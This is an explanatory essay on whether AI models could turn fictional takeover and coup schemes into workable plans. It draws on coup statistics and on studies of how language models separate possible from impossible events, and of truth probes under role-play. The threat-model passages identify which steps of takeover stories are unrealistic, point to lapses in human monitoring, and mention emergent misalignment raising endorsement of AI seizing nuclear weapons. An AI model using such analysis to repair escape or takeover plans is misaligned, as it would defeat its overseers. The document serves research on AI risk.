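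The size of the effect depends on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, the share making the error fell to 56%. It was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated each statement on a scale. According to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many people in a hundred, instead of probabilities.

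A reader of *Conjunction Fallacy* objected that two inconsistent estimates don't show which one is wrong. The Istanbul forecasters may have overrated the invasion story, or they may have underrated the suspension by itself because they couldn't think of what might lead to it. In the second case, the story would have supplied a cause they had missed. Ranking the longer story higher was still a mistake, and people who compare takeover plans by reading them could easily repeat it. Whether language models do so is a separate question.

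### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects more broadly to reasoning from stories. He begins with a distortion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Existential Risks* (2002). Hardly anyone makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out, although this may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

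Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for each distortion of this kind would not be enough, because stories don't contain probability distributions. An author has to decide what is behind a door even if the character has no idea. He illustrates the point with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

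He also argues that nearly all the work of finding the right answer among many possibilities lies in narrowing them down to the few worth asking about. Picking one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits of evidence, since each bit halves the field, and after 98 bits four candidates still remain. Someone who starts by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities with no evidence that singles it out.

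Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the films as something that happened elsewhere, like an episode in the history of another planet, and wonder whether it will happen here too, even though they don't believe the films. He once did this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional. He does accept as evidence that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not include what Vinge really expected to happen.

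If Yudkowsky is right, a scheme's success in a story is very weak evidence that it would succeed in reality. Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that most such schemes would fail. Supporting that claim means also assuming that a scheme chosen for reasons unrelated to workability does about as well as other untested schemes of the same ambition, and that most of those fail. Records exist for one kind of takeover, but they cover only the schemes that somebody tried.

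### What happens in real coups

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. They still maintain the list, adding an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and have announced substantial revisions.

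About half of coup attempts succeed, a higher rate than most fictional villains achieve, but that figure leaves out plots that never became attempts. Powell and Thyne exclude these because the press often misses them and because governments have reasons to invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois includes some, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Successes make up 54% of the attempts and 41% of the total when conspiracies are included, though an unknown number of conspiracies left no record.

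Plotters also choose when to act. *Coups and regimes*, a draft study that uses Powell and Thyne's data, points out that failure can mean prison, exile or death, so people launch a coup only when they have some assurance of success. It counts 491 coups since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), or about one coup for every 25 country-years. Presumably many would-be plotters with poor prospects never made an attempt. Nobody faces these risks when a language model writes a plan, so nothing similar filters out hopeless plans.

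Most coup leaders are insiders. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that soldiers lead a majority of coups, that high-ranking officers are the largest group of leaders, and that civilians lead only a small number. These figures offer little support for the idea of an outsider taking power with a brilliant plan, and they don't include a success rate for seizing the world.

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh uses 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He describes a coup as a coordination game, rejecting the views that it is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of a coordination game as a situation in which each person "has an incentive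 to do what others are doing" and therefore chooses according to beliefs about what the others will do. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, this fits a coup because people on the ground can hardly tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

Suppose an officer gains the same amount from backing the winner, whichever side that is, and loses the same amount from backing the loser. The officer will join a coup if it seems more than 50% likely to succeed and oppose it otherwise, whatever they think of the government. If every officer reasons this way, a coup can succeed or fail because officers expect it to, and a small change in what they expect of one another can make the whole army switch sides.

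The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, retells Singh's example of Moscow in 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament. A story that settled the coup with a battle would have had the plotters win.

Orbach finds the theory useful but disputes Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so the plot collapsed when news spread that he had survived. In Japan in 1936, undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor, whose authority they regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress the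 revolt. In Turkey in 2016, crowds and opposition parties helped to defeat the coup.

Singh and Orbach disagree about what shapes expectations, but both hold that the outcome depends on what many people outside the plot expect of one another. Novelists lose most of these expectations when they cut the cast to a dozen. A good political novel can convey them, though it is hard to dramatise two thousand officers waiting to see what the others do.

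### Fiction that gets things right

Most of what happens in a realistic story still fits the real world. "Truth in Fiction" (1978), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives an influential account of why. No Sherlock Holmes story says that Holmes has only two nostrils, but readers rightly assume it. Lewis's first analysis considers the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if some such world where the claim holds is closer to the actual world than any such world where it fails. His second analysis measures closeness to the world as the author's community believed it to be. On either analysis, readers fill in whatever the author leaves unsaid with ordinary facts about gravity, geography and human bodies. An author who contradicted many of those facts would lose readers, so the background of a thriller is mostly accurate.

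Lewis also discusses a fictional scheme with a faulty step. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a murderer used a snake that could climb a bell rope. The zoologist Carl Gans thought the snake was a Russell's viper and objected that this species cannot climb ropes, so either it reached the victim some other way or Holmes had not solved the case. Lewis recognized that his first analysis supports Gans. Under Lewis's second analysis, the snake can climb if Conan Doyle's contemporaries generally believed it could. Under both, the default covers only what an author leaves unsaid. Authors usually spell out a scheme's clever steps, so the default covers those steps least.

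Some authors research the scheme as well. *Ghost Fleet* (2015), P. W. Singer and August Cole's novel about a future war between the great powers, has hundreds of endnotes. Armed forces have also commissioned fiction. Karl Schroeder wrote *Crisis in Zefra* (2005) for the Canadian military, and the French defence ministry recruited science-fiction writers for a "Red Team" to imagine future threats. These projects are meant mainly to widen officers' ideas of what could happen, so their scenarios only have to be possible. Tversky and Kahneman accepted this use of scenarios but objected to relying on them to estimate probabilities.

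Stories about AI takeover include some of the most technical fiction of this kind. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, follows an AI that comes to identify with a fictional villain named Clippy. The story draws on published machine-learning research and has an annotated version. Its plot still depends on the system improving through "a bit of luck", the researcher going out to the bars and then sleeping through the important hours, and the alarms staying silent. The narrator concedes that if nobody had noticed the AI, it would have had better odds by waiting. The AI cannot be sure it has gone unnoticed, so it hurries. This motive is reasonable, but it also suits the story's fast pace, with chapter titles that begin at "1 Second".

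*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* is a shorter attempt at the same thing. Its author found writing it useful for safety because it showed, for example, how rivalry between countries could hinder a joint response. A reader praised the story for mostly avoiding steps that would take a miracle, but named several weak ones. "Trained to maximise profit" is about as quick to write as "trained to code", but the reader thought the first would require simulating practically the entire world. The reader also doubted that developers would leave such a system unwatched when they first let it act outside the simulation. The author answered that engineers do sometimes leave a training run alone for a day, but this plot, like the other story's, depends on people not watching at the right time.

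AI 2027, a scenario written by forecasters, comes with supporting research and has two endings, one in which AI takes control and one in which developers slow down. Most stories have only one ending, but two are still far from a distribution of possible outcomes.

### Which parts are likely to be wrong

Nobody seems to have counted the errors in fictional takeover schemes, but it is easier to guess where they are than how many there are. The setting is mostly right, for Lewis's reason. Most single steps are possible, since many readers would notice an impossible one. The connections between steps are less realistic, because authors skip how long each step takes, how many people have to know about it and what happens if it runs late. The reactions of people outside the scheme are probably the least realistic, because these people sleep, obey or rise up together whenever the author needs them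 to.

Perhaps between a tenth and a third of the steps in an ordinary thriller's scheme would need replacing, and fewer in a carefully researched one. Even a small share of bad steps makes a scheme much less likely to succeed. If two steps of the twelve-step scheme have a 10% chance of working instead of 80%, the chance of complete success falls from 6.9% to about 0.1%.

So a fictional scheme can be largely accurate and still almost certain to fail. Premise 2 is probably true of most fictional schemes as originally written, but it is much less certain for schemes that somebody has repaired. In the example, replacing the two bad steps with ordinary ones would make success 64 times as likely, though someone would first have to recognise which two were bad.

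## Whether models separate possible events from impossible ones

To repair a fictional scheme, a model would have to recognise which steps are impossible or unlikely. Researchers have tested a much simpler version of this ability, using single sentences about mostly everyday events. Some studies compare the probabilities that a model assigns to different sentences. Others examine the numbers inside the model as it processes the sentences, and these studies suggest that models are better at separating possible events from impossible ones than the probabilities indicate.

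An event's modal category is whether it is ordinary, unusual or impossible. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses four categories, which can be illustrated with ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable. Chilling it with snow is improbable, because it would work but few people do it. Chilling it with fire is impossible, because it breaks a law of nature. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable, because yesterday isn't something anyone could use on a drink, even in a fairy tale.

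### Reporting bias

A model trained on text learns how often people write about things, which can differ greatly from how often those things happen. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias. They question an assumption common among people who extract knowledge from text with software, that the two frequencies match. People rarely write down what everyone already knows, and they write a great deal about what surprises them. Roughly,

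accounts of an event ≈ (times it happens × accounts per occurrence) + invented accounts

Since 1950, for example, there has been one coup for every 25 country-years, or one for every 9,000 or so days on which a country had none. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each coup leads to 1,000 articles, and that one in 1,000 days without a coup leads to an article about the army staying in its barracks. A corpus would then contain about 110 articles on coups for every article on an obedient army. Someone who knew the world only from this corpus, and took it at face value, would think that armies hardly ever obey.

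Fiction affects the last term, because apart from mistakes and lies, every account of an impossible event is invented. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a wizard plucking a scale from his fire-breathing dragon. "Dragon" is an extremely likely word after "fire-breathing" in that sentence, although dragons don't exist. A model that gives it a high probability is predicting the text correctly, so the probability of a sentence can't be a pure measure of whether the event it describes could happen.

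### Sentence probability as a test of plausibility

Language models give long sentences and sentences with rare words low probabilities, whatever the sentences describe. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one respect, such as a single word or the word order. A sentence's score is usually the logarithm of its probability. A model gets a pair right if it gives the more plausible sentence the higher score, so guessing would get half the pairs right.

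In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) ran this test on five base models. The largest was MPT, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). In three of the four sets of pairs in the table below, they swapped who did what to whom, so both sentences contained the same words. In the set with the actor, they changed the object of the verb instead. They also asked people to rate how plausible each sentence was, and counted how often the average ratings put the two sentences in the right order.

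| Example of a pair | Number of pairs | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 100% | 93–98% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 395 | 99% | 86–93% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 100% | 79–89% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 95% | 74–84% |

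The models did almost as well as people when one of the two events was impossible. They did worse when one was only unlikely, and worst on pairs like the nanny and the boy, where the answer depends on what people in different social positions usually do to one another. Only two of the five models scored "The principal scolded the child" higher than the reverse. Larger models did better on these social pairs, but even MPT did much worse than people.

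Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may explain part of the gap. People have more reason to write about a child scolding a principal than the reverse, so unlikely events may appear in text about as often as likely ones. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, hardly appear at all. The impossible sentences also break a rule of word use, since "bought" requires a living buyer, and a model can learn such rules from text without learning much about the world.

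Comparisons between unrelated sentences were much less informative. Swapping the roles in a sentence changed people's ratings a great deal but changed the models' scores little. In the social pairs, BERT's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, so the choice of words almost determined the score. Replacing the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", changed the models' scores more than it should have. The correlation between the scores of synonymous sentences was between 0.27 and 0.56 for the models, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings.

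Kauf and colleagues conclude that the raw probability of a description can't be used directly to judge how plausible it is. Plans are even harder to compare this way than sentences, because two plans for the same goal usually share few words and differ in length. One plan may be more probable only because its words are more common.

### When the impossible sentence stays on topic

Minimal pairs can also mislead, because the words in the possible sentence are often ones that commonly appear together. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor", "doctor" names a likely discoverer, but it also tends to appear near "cure" and "disease". A model could get such pairs right just by tracking which words go together.

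Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two explanations by varying the last word. A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though neither typically does, while medication and stamps cannot discover anything. Of the four words, only "patient" and "medication" are closely related to medicine. The researchers compared 154 English pairs of this kind in base models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, drawn from ten families. The table gives the range across the 40 models in their English results.

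| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible ending was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8–98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1–98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0–79.4% |
| guest | stamp | 68.4–84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8–42.6% |

Every model scored below chance on the comparison in the last row. The models usually gave a higher probability to an on-topic substance that couldn't have found the cure than to an off-topic person who could have. On the same comparison with 57 Mandarin pairs, models trained on Mandarin scored between 22% and 50%.

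More training did not help. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Before training, the version with 1.4 billion parameters scored at chance on everything. After training, it was right on every doctor–stamp pair, but its score on the guest–medication pairs had fallen from 46% to 25%. It had learned which words belong together, and on the guest–medication pairs that knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

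Predicting words related to the topic is sensible for a text predictor, since people seldom change the subject in the middle of a sentence, and human readers show a similar tendency in experiments. The test is also narrow, with small sets of sentences and impossible events that all involve a lifeless thing doing what only a living one can do. Michaelov and colleagues found that some of the effect comes from how common the words are, but relatedness still had an effect after they controlled for this statistically.

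This is a concern for text about takeovers because thrillers stick closely to details that fit a coup, such as colonels, radio stations and sealed orders. Real plots can fail because of something unrelated, such as a dentist who overhears a patient and calls the police. The result may not carry over to longer text. If it does, a model would give higher probability to steps that suit the story than to duller steps that could really happen.

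### Four categories in order

Hu and colleagues obtained a better result for sentence probability. They wrote 70 beginnings, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each an ending from every category: an oven, an airfryer, a freezer and a sigh. They then measured the surprisal of each ending c after its beginning p,

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

averaged over the tokens in the ending. A less probable ending has a higher surprisal.

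The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. In all five models, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings, higher for improbable ones, higher still for impossible ones, and highest for inconceivable ones. The differences remained when the researchers allowed for how common the endings were. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models must have learned more than which phrases occur in their training data.

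The categories are not entirely clear-cut. When 149 people sorted the same descriptions, they agreed with the researchers on 96% of the probable ones and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but on only 63% of the impossible ones and 55% of the improbable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2. That difference was not statistically significant, although the models' probabilities did distinguish the two categories.

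These results are compatible with the guest and medication examples, because Hu and colleagues compared averages over many items and did not set out to pair on-topic impossibilities with off-topic possibilities. The models they tested also distinguished probable from improbable events more reliably than those tested by Kauf and colleagues. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because their events are physical, while the earlier ones were mostly social. Social events depend more on context. An actor might well win a battle against rivals at an audition, for example, but there are few situations in which people chill drinks with snow. If this explanation is right, it should be harder for models to distinguish probable takeovers from improbable ones, because takeovers are highly social events.

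### How to build a modal difference vector

A model may contain information that its output probabilities obscure. Each layer of the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can test whether activations contain a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes them as input. Kauf and colleagues trained probes to detect plausibility and found that they could do so in the middle and late layers, though less well for unlikely events than for impossible ones.

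Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, use a simpler method. For each pair of categories they look for one direction in the space of activations that separates the two, which they call a modal difference vector. To build the one for probable and impossible events, they do the following:

1. Take a minimal pair, such as chilling a drink with ice and chilling it with fire, and run the model on each sentence separately.
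2. Record the activations at the full stop, in one chosen layer. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the activations for the impossible sentence from those for the probable one.
4. Do the same for all the other pairs and average the results.

If r₊ and r₋ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair, and there are n pairs, the vector is

v = (1/n) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)

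To sort a new pair of sentences, the researchers project each sentence's activations onto the vector v by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The sentence with the larger total counts as the probable one.

A toy example with two activations instead of thousands shows why the averaging matters. Suppose the activations are (5, 1) for ice and (2, 2) for fire, so the difference is (3, −1). For a cake in an oven and a cake in a freezer they are (6, 4) and (1, 3), with a difference of (5, 1). The average difference is (4, 0). The differences in the second number had nothing to do with possibility, and they cancel out. For a new pair, smashing a pumpkin with a hammer at (3, 7) and with a leaf at (1, 8), the projections are 12 and 4, so the method correctly picks the hammer.

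The researchers chose the layer by cross-validation on pairs from the 70 items in *Shades of Zero*, building the vector from four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. The harder test used three other sets of sentences, including the one with the teacher and the laptop and the English pairs from Michaelov and colleagues.

### What the vectors sort correctly

Lepori and colleagues tested 11 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. On the new sentences, the vectors in models with at least 2 billion parameters separated every pair of categories the researchers could test at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. They also did better than random directions and the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text. In smaller models the results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating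 probable events from inconceivable ones.

Only five of the 11 models have more than 2 billion parameters, and four of the other six are versions of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. The change may therefore be due to better training as well as larger size.

The most informative comparison uses pairs of sentences in which an on-topic word makes one of the events impossible. Michaelov and colleagues also tested all five of the larger models, whose probabilities got between 16.8% and 39.4% of these pairs right. Modal difference vectors reliably separated such pairs, and also succeeded on pairs that contain the same words in a different order. Each of the other methods succeeded on at most one of the two sets.

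So a model can give the wrong sentence the higher probability even when its activations distinguish the two correctly. Premise 3 of the argument from fiction could be true either because models lack information about what would work or because they have it but don't use it. For simple impossibilities, these results count against the first explanation.

The results on these pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two papers label the sentences differently. Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible for medication to discover a cure. Lepori and colleagues classify the same kind of sentence as inconceivable, because it breaks a rule about what can be the subject of a verb. The vectors therefore succeed here at separating improbable events from inconceivable ones, which is one of the easier distinctions. Only one of the three new sets contains events that are impossible without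 being inconceivable.

The order in which the distinctions appear supports this reading. The researchers could already separate inconceivable events from the rest in small models, in early layers, and early in the training of one OLMo model. The distinction between probable and impossible events emerged next, then the one between probable and improbable, and finally the one between improbable and impossible. Hu and colleagues had also found that the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged last in a model's output probabilities, and young children tend to call improbable events impossible too.

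The vectors also predict how much people's answers differ. Lepori and colleagues fitted one simple statistical model to those answers using each sentence's projections onto three of the vectors, and another using only the sentence's probability. They illustrate the difference between the two with predictions from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 about whether people would call an event possible.

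| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change from row to row, while those from the vectors follow people's answers closely except in the last row, where the event is impossible only because of a quantity. One example is weak evidence, but quantities matter a lot in schemes, because a step that works in five days may have no chance of working in five hours.

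### Whether the model uses this information

Activations can carry information that has no effect on what a model writes, so Lepori and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. They had Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) continue 30 sentence beginnings they had written, with and without steering towards the improbable, the impossible or the inconceivable.

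Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When steered towards the impossible, it produced "new song", "video game" and "snake". Other results were less convincing. For example, Llama still had someone hit a ball with a bat when steered towards the inconceivable. The researchers measured the effect by having the unsteered model score the continuations. Average surprisal was lowest without steering and increased with steering towards the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable, in that order.

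They call this evidence preliminary. It also doesn't show whether the direction of the push mattered or only its size. Large changes to a model's activations tend to make its output stranger whatever their direction, and the push towards the inconceivable may simply have been the largest of the three. The steered text was compared only with unsteered text, so adding random vectors of the same lengths would be a useful further test.

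### From sentences to schemes

All of these tests use single sentences, and the impossible ones break a law of nature or a rule about what words can mean. A fictional coup usually breaks neither. For example, "The colonel persuaded the garrison to stay in its barracks" describes something colonels have done. Whether this would work in a particular coup depends on what several thousand other people expect, how long the persuading takes and who hears about it first, and the sentence includes none of this.

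A scheme can also be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is probable. A model that classified every sentence correctly would label all twelve steps of the earlier example as probable, although the whole scheme had only a 7% chance of success. Judging a plan requires assessing how its steps depend on one another, which is a different task with its own tests.

Of these tests, the social pairs in Kauf and colleagues' work are the closest to the steps of a coup, and the best model got 84% of them right. If a model could judge single steps this accurately, it would have a 71% chance of flagging both bad steps in a twelve-step scheme that had two. On average it would also flag 1.6 of the ten good steps, so about half of the steps it flagged would be sound. The assumed accuracy is generous, because the test asks the model to choose the better of two nearly identical sentences, which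 is easier than judging a step in a plan with no corrected version for comparison.

The vectors might do better, but the evidence for them is that projections onto the vector for probable and improbable events correlate very well with people's ratings of how likely an event is. Those ratings are a good guide to the truth about ice and snow, but a worse one for political forecasts. The professionals in Istanbul, for example, rated a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. A vector that reproduces human judgement could reproduce that mistake. Role-play raises a further question about truth probes, which look for a similar direction separating true statements from false ones.

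Kauf and colleagues thought that longer texts might reveal even larger departures from real-world knowledge, and they listed sequences of events as a subject for future work. Longer texts also add context, which their test deliberately left out. They note that enough backstory can make even a laptop buying a teacher plausible, and that earlier experiments had found this effect in both human readers and language models. In a novel, two hundred pages may have prepared the reader for the colonel's success by the time he addresses the garrison. A model that predicts novels well should then give that success a high probability, regardless of the odds in a real barracks.

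## Whether models internally mark text as fiction, role-play or staged

A model can assign a high probability to the colonel's success while its activations also carry the information that he is a character in a novel. That information might let the model set aside the novel's assumptions when someone asks for a plan that would really work. Researchers have looked for such information mainly with truth probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

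### How a truth probe works

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark described the best-known truth probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They ran models on simple, uncontroversial true and false statements and found that one direction in the space of activations roughly separates the two. The simplest way to find this direction is almost the same as for a modal difference vector, but uses true and false statements instead of probable and impossible events. Projecting a new statement's activations onto the direction gives its truth reading. Probes trained on one set of facts worked well on others. Pushing activations along the direction also made a model more likely to call a false statement true, so the direction affects what the model writes.

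*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a program that only predicts text would learn such a direction, and tests it in a very small model. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that works out whether the text so far is accurate can therefore predict the rest better. The small model memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and learned to separate true from false only much later. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models fitted the same pattern.

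If this explanation is right, novels are a hard case because they can mix fact and invention. A thriller, for example, sets an invented plot among real streets and ministries, whereas nearly everything in a good encyclopaedia is true. The explanation also suggests that a truth reading will depend partly on the surrounding text.

### How context changes the reading

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much the surrounding text matters. They used two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo, all now old. In one test, the model reads that a picture shows four children playing in water, then reads the claim that the children are wet. In another, it reads premises from school science, then an answer to a question.

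In the smaller Llama model, one probe gave the science answers an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared without premises. The average rose to 0.78 with premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 with premises that contradicted it, which is reasonable because those premises are relevant to the answer. But an unrelated premise also moved the probe's reading, about 0.9 times as far as the relevant one did, and a string of random characters moved it slightly further than the relevant one. Training a probe of the same type on examples that included premises cut both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6.

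When Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's activations towards "false", the readings of the claims it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use its reading of one sentence when it processes the next. In its later layers, the instruction-trained version of OLMo tended more than the base version to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own reading of them.

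A novel is a long series of such assertions. If page 200 states that the garrison has defected to the colonel, a probe applied on page 201 may give a high reading to "the colonel commands the garrison". That sentence is true in the story, in roughly the sense the philosopher David Lewis analysed, so the high reading would not mean the model had mistaken the story for fact.

Models can also represent more than one account of the same events. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang on short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Simple probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

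### Conversations and stories

Role-play in a conversation can reverse a truth reading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran most of their tests on Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. They used yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and took a reading φ for both possible answers to each question q. Adding up the differences gives a margin:

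margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

The margin is positive when right answers look more factual to the probe than wrong ones, and negative when the probe has them backwards.

In a warm-up exercise, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's margin turned negative. The probe may have learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So the researchers trained a new probe to pick out the true answer in both ordinary and opposite-day examples.

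Even this more robust probe reversed during role-play. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma that it had not written. In one, an assistant discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. A conversation on consciousness in which Gemma did take part gave a similar result. When two speakers argued for and against their own consciousness, the reading switched back and forth between the two sides.

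The question of whether a model is conscious is a poor test of factual knowledge because people disagree about the answer. The conversation about chakras is better evidence, which is partly why the researchers included it.

A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story changed the readings much less, which is a fairly encouraging sign that models keep fiction separate from fact. It also suggests that how a user asks for a takeover plan matters. A request for a chapter of a thriller is labelled as fiction, but a long conversation in which the model speaks as a rebel general may lose that label.

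### What role-play does to false beliefs

In the most detailed study of role-play, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Niccolò Machiavelli, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One that Darwin would probably have believed was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Because all the statements are false, their truth can't explain any difference between the two sets.

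The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- They described the character in a prompt.
- They put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the prompt, without giving the name.
- They fine-tuned the model lightly, on 300 answers written in character.
- They used a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself as the character.
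- They produced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This method involves no historical character.

They trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact. To compare models, they rescaled each raw reading r using the average readings for false and true statements, r_F and r_T:

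rescaled reading = (r − r_F) / (r_T − r_F)

An average false statement then scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The researchers also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, they attributed a false claim to the model, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended the claim. In another, they counted how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

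| Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting also barely changed the truth reading, although the prompted model stayed in character on every question about its identity. In Qwen, the rises were smaller but in the same order (+0.04, +0.089 and +0.15).

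The table combines figures measured in different ways. The +0.28 covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% and 82% cover 13 categories, including plain facts about geography. The +0.124 is the change for falsehoods the character believed minus the change for those the character rejected. It comes from layer 30, where the original Llama probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. In layer 56, where the probe worked well, the same difference was +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for light fine-tuning. The contrast between those two methods therefore holds up, although the +0.124 itself deserves little weight.

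A lightly trained model playing Darwin will talk fluently about the aether but usually back down when questioned, often while still speaking as Darwin. After character training, Llama became much more committed and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model.

One of the 13 categories in the misalignment tests is close to the subject of takeovers. It includes false statements, such as the claim that AI systems should seize control of nuclear weapons when this is beneficial. Emergent misalignment raised the truth reading for this category by 0.12 in Llama and by 0.03 in a third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, but lowered it by 0.10 in Qwen 3. These statements are about what AI systems should do, so even a large rise would not have shown that a model had become more confident that a takeover would succeed.

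### The protection gap

Role-play did have a small effect on the truth readings. In both models, playing a character tended to lower the readings of all kinds of statements, but it lowered the readings of the character's own false beliefs least. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

gap = (change for falsehoods the character believed) − (change for falsehoods the character rejected)

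In layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 for prompting, +0.93 for light fine-tuning, +0.46 for the 32 questions and answers, and +0.56 for character training. These gaps are in the probe's original units, so they can't be compared with the rises in the table. In Qwen, 32 facts about the right person's life produced a positive gap on average, while passages of encyclopaedic text and facts about other characters did not.

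After light fine-tuning, the falsehoods that Llama's characters believed still did not read as fully true. Their average rescaled reading was 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. The training had raised their average by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above the average of zero for false statements.

That high starting point is consistent with the researchers' caution that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Outdated science sounds plausible and is common in old books. The researchers partly address this concern with another probe, which they trained to pick out the falsehoods a character would have endorsed. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth probe is not simply detecting what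 the character would say, although it could still be detecting plausibility.

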